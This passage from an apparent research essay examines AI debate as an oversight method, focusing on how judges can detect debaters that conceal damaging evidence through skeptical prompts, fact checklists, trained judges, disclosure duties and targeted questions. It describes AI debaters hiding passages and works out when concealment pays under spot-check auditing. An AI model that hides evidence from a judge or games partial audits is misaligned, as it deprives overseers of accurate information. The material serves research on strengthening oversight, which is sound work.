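Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, had models play a party game called The Chameleon. Every player except the chameleon knows a secret word. Each player says one word, and then they all vote on who the chameleon is. A vague word is suspicious, because the chameleon has to avoid being specific. If caught, the chameleon can still win by guessing the secret word in one try. In four-player games, copies of GPT-5 caught the chameleon 64% of the time, well above chance, so they can infer something from how others talk, though the chameleon may also have given itself away with a word that didn't fit. The other players revealed so much about the secret word that the chameleon won every game.

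If models behave the same way in debates, their main weakness will be failing to notice what a debater left out. Telling them exactly what is missing might help, but this would need to be tested.

### Making a judge more skeptical

A debater may say nothing about a point because the story contains no evidence on it. A judge who assumes the worst would then punish him for being honest. A good remedy has to help the judge distinguish hidden evidence from evidence that doesn't exist.

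Telling the judge to be suspicious is the easiest option and probably the worst. Fox and his co-authors tried new wording, voting among judges and automated searches for better prompts. These methods changed how often judges complained that something was missing, but judges still couldn't reliably tell incomplete notes from complete ones. In some tasks, judges who can't see the source are already too suspicious. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), AI judges without the source marked 73% to 80% of the text of error-free answers as wrong, compared with 25% to 57% when they could see it. More capable judges did hardly any better without the source.

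A more specific instruction worked better for medical notes. It told the AI to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. A single prompt that did this caught 37% of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. A slower version that checked each fact separately caught 25% and wrongly flagged 3%. If one note in ten were incomplete, about 40% of the notes flagged by the single prompt would be incomplete, compared with about half of those flagged by the slower version.

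A debate judge could similarly list the evidence she would expect if each answer were true, then check whether anyone had quoted it. But the medical judges took their lists from the transcript, while a debate judge who hasn't read the story would have to guess what it might contain. She would probably blame honest debaters more often for not quoting passages that don't exist.

Robinson and colleagues tested a program that uses a model's own ratings of an adviser's suggestions to estimate how much to trust the adviser. The program restored performance under harmful advice to about the level without advice, and kept most of the benefit of good advice. It would be less useful in debates where two copies of one model take turns defending right and wrong answers, because a judge could learn little from a debater's record about which side it is defending now.

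Training a judge on debates and then revealing the right answers is more promising. Khan and his co-authors made GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker model, a more accurate judge by training it on 569 debates between people, each labeled with the correct answer. Training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning instead lowered its accuracy. Showing GPT-4-Turbo a few judged debates with the right answers raised its accuracy by up to 6 percentage points. These judges may have become better at reading arguments without becoming more suspicious of omissions, since nobody measured the two separately.

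People kept overrating senders in the urn game despite getting feedback after every round. AI judges can train on far more examples, so noisy feedback should hinder them less.

How much the judge's skepticism hurts honest debaters depends on the training examples. If nine in ten silent debaters were hiding something during training, the judge will learn to treat silence as damning, even if most silent debaters she meets later have nothing to show. Developers would need to include questions on which the source contains no relevant evidence, about as often as they expect such questions in use. They would also need questions with known answers. A judge trained on short stories may not apply what she learned to other subjects, such as drug trials.

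A duty to disclose would require each debater to quote the passage that most damages its own answer, or to state that there is none. No experiment seems to have tested this in AI debate. The duty could help even when both debaters have read the same story, because a debater may fail to quote the passage that damages its opponent's answer. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the most common cause of wrong verdicts was that the debater with the right answer chose poor quotations. If the opponent also had to disclose the damaging passage, the judge would have a second chance to see it.

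Such a duty needs enforcement. Suppose developers check one debate in ten against the full source, and a debater who hides a damaging passage wins unless they catch him. Hiding it is then worthwhile unless the penalty is more than nine times the value of a win. If developers punish only proven concealment, a debater who truthfully states that there is no damaging passage would not be punished. But one who overlooks a passage would receive the same penalty as one who hides it, so debaters might protect themselves by quoting everything that could possibly count as damaging. Grossman feared that disclosure laws would have the same effect on sellers. In a 900-word debate, these quotations would leave little room for anything else.

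The judge can also question the silent side directly, but so far this has made little difference to accuracy in debates. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' study were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters, and AI judges did slightly worse when the debate included questions. Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect in preliminary tests. With a lone adviser, AI judges became more accurate with more rounds of questions, but human judges often failed to get the evidence they needed.

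A judge who hasn't read the story may not know what to ask, like Grossman's house buyer. When she does know, a question such as "Where was the captain when the engine failed?" puts a marker where the evidence should be, and markers helped the models in *AbsenceBench*. The debater then has to quote a passage, refuse to answer, or say that the story doesn't mention it. An opponent who knows the story can refute that last answer with a single quotation if it is false, but not if it is true. Asking a specific question therefore protects an honest debater better than general suspicion does, but this depends on having an opponent, because a lone adviser hiding the passage would give the same answer as one with nothing to show.
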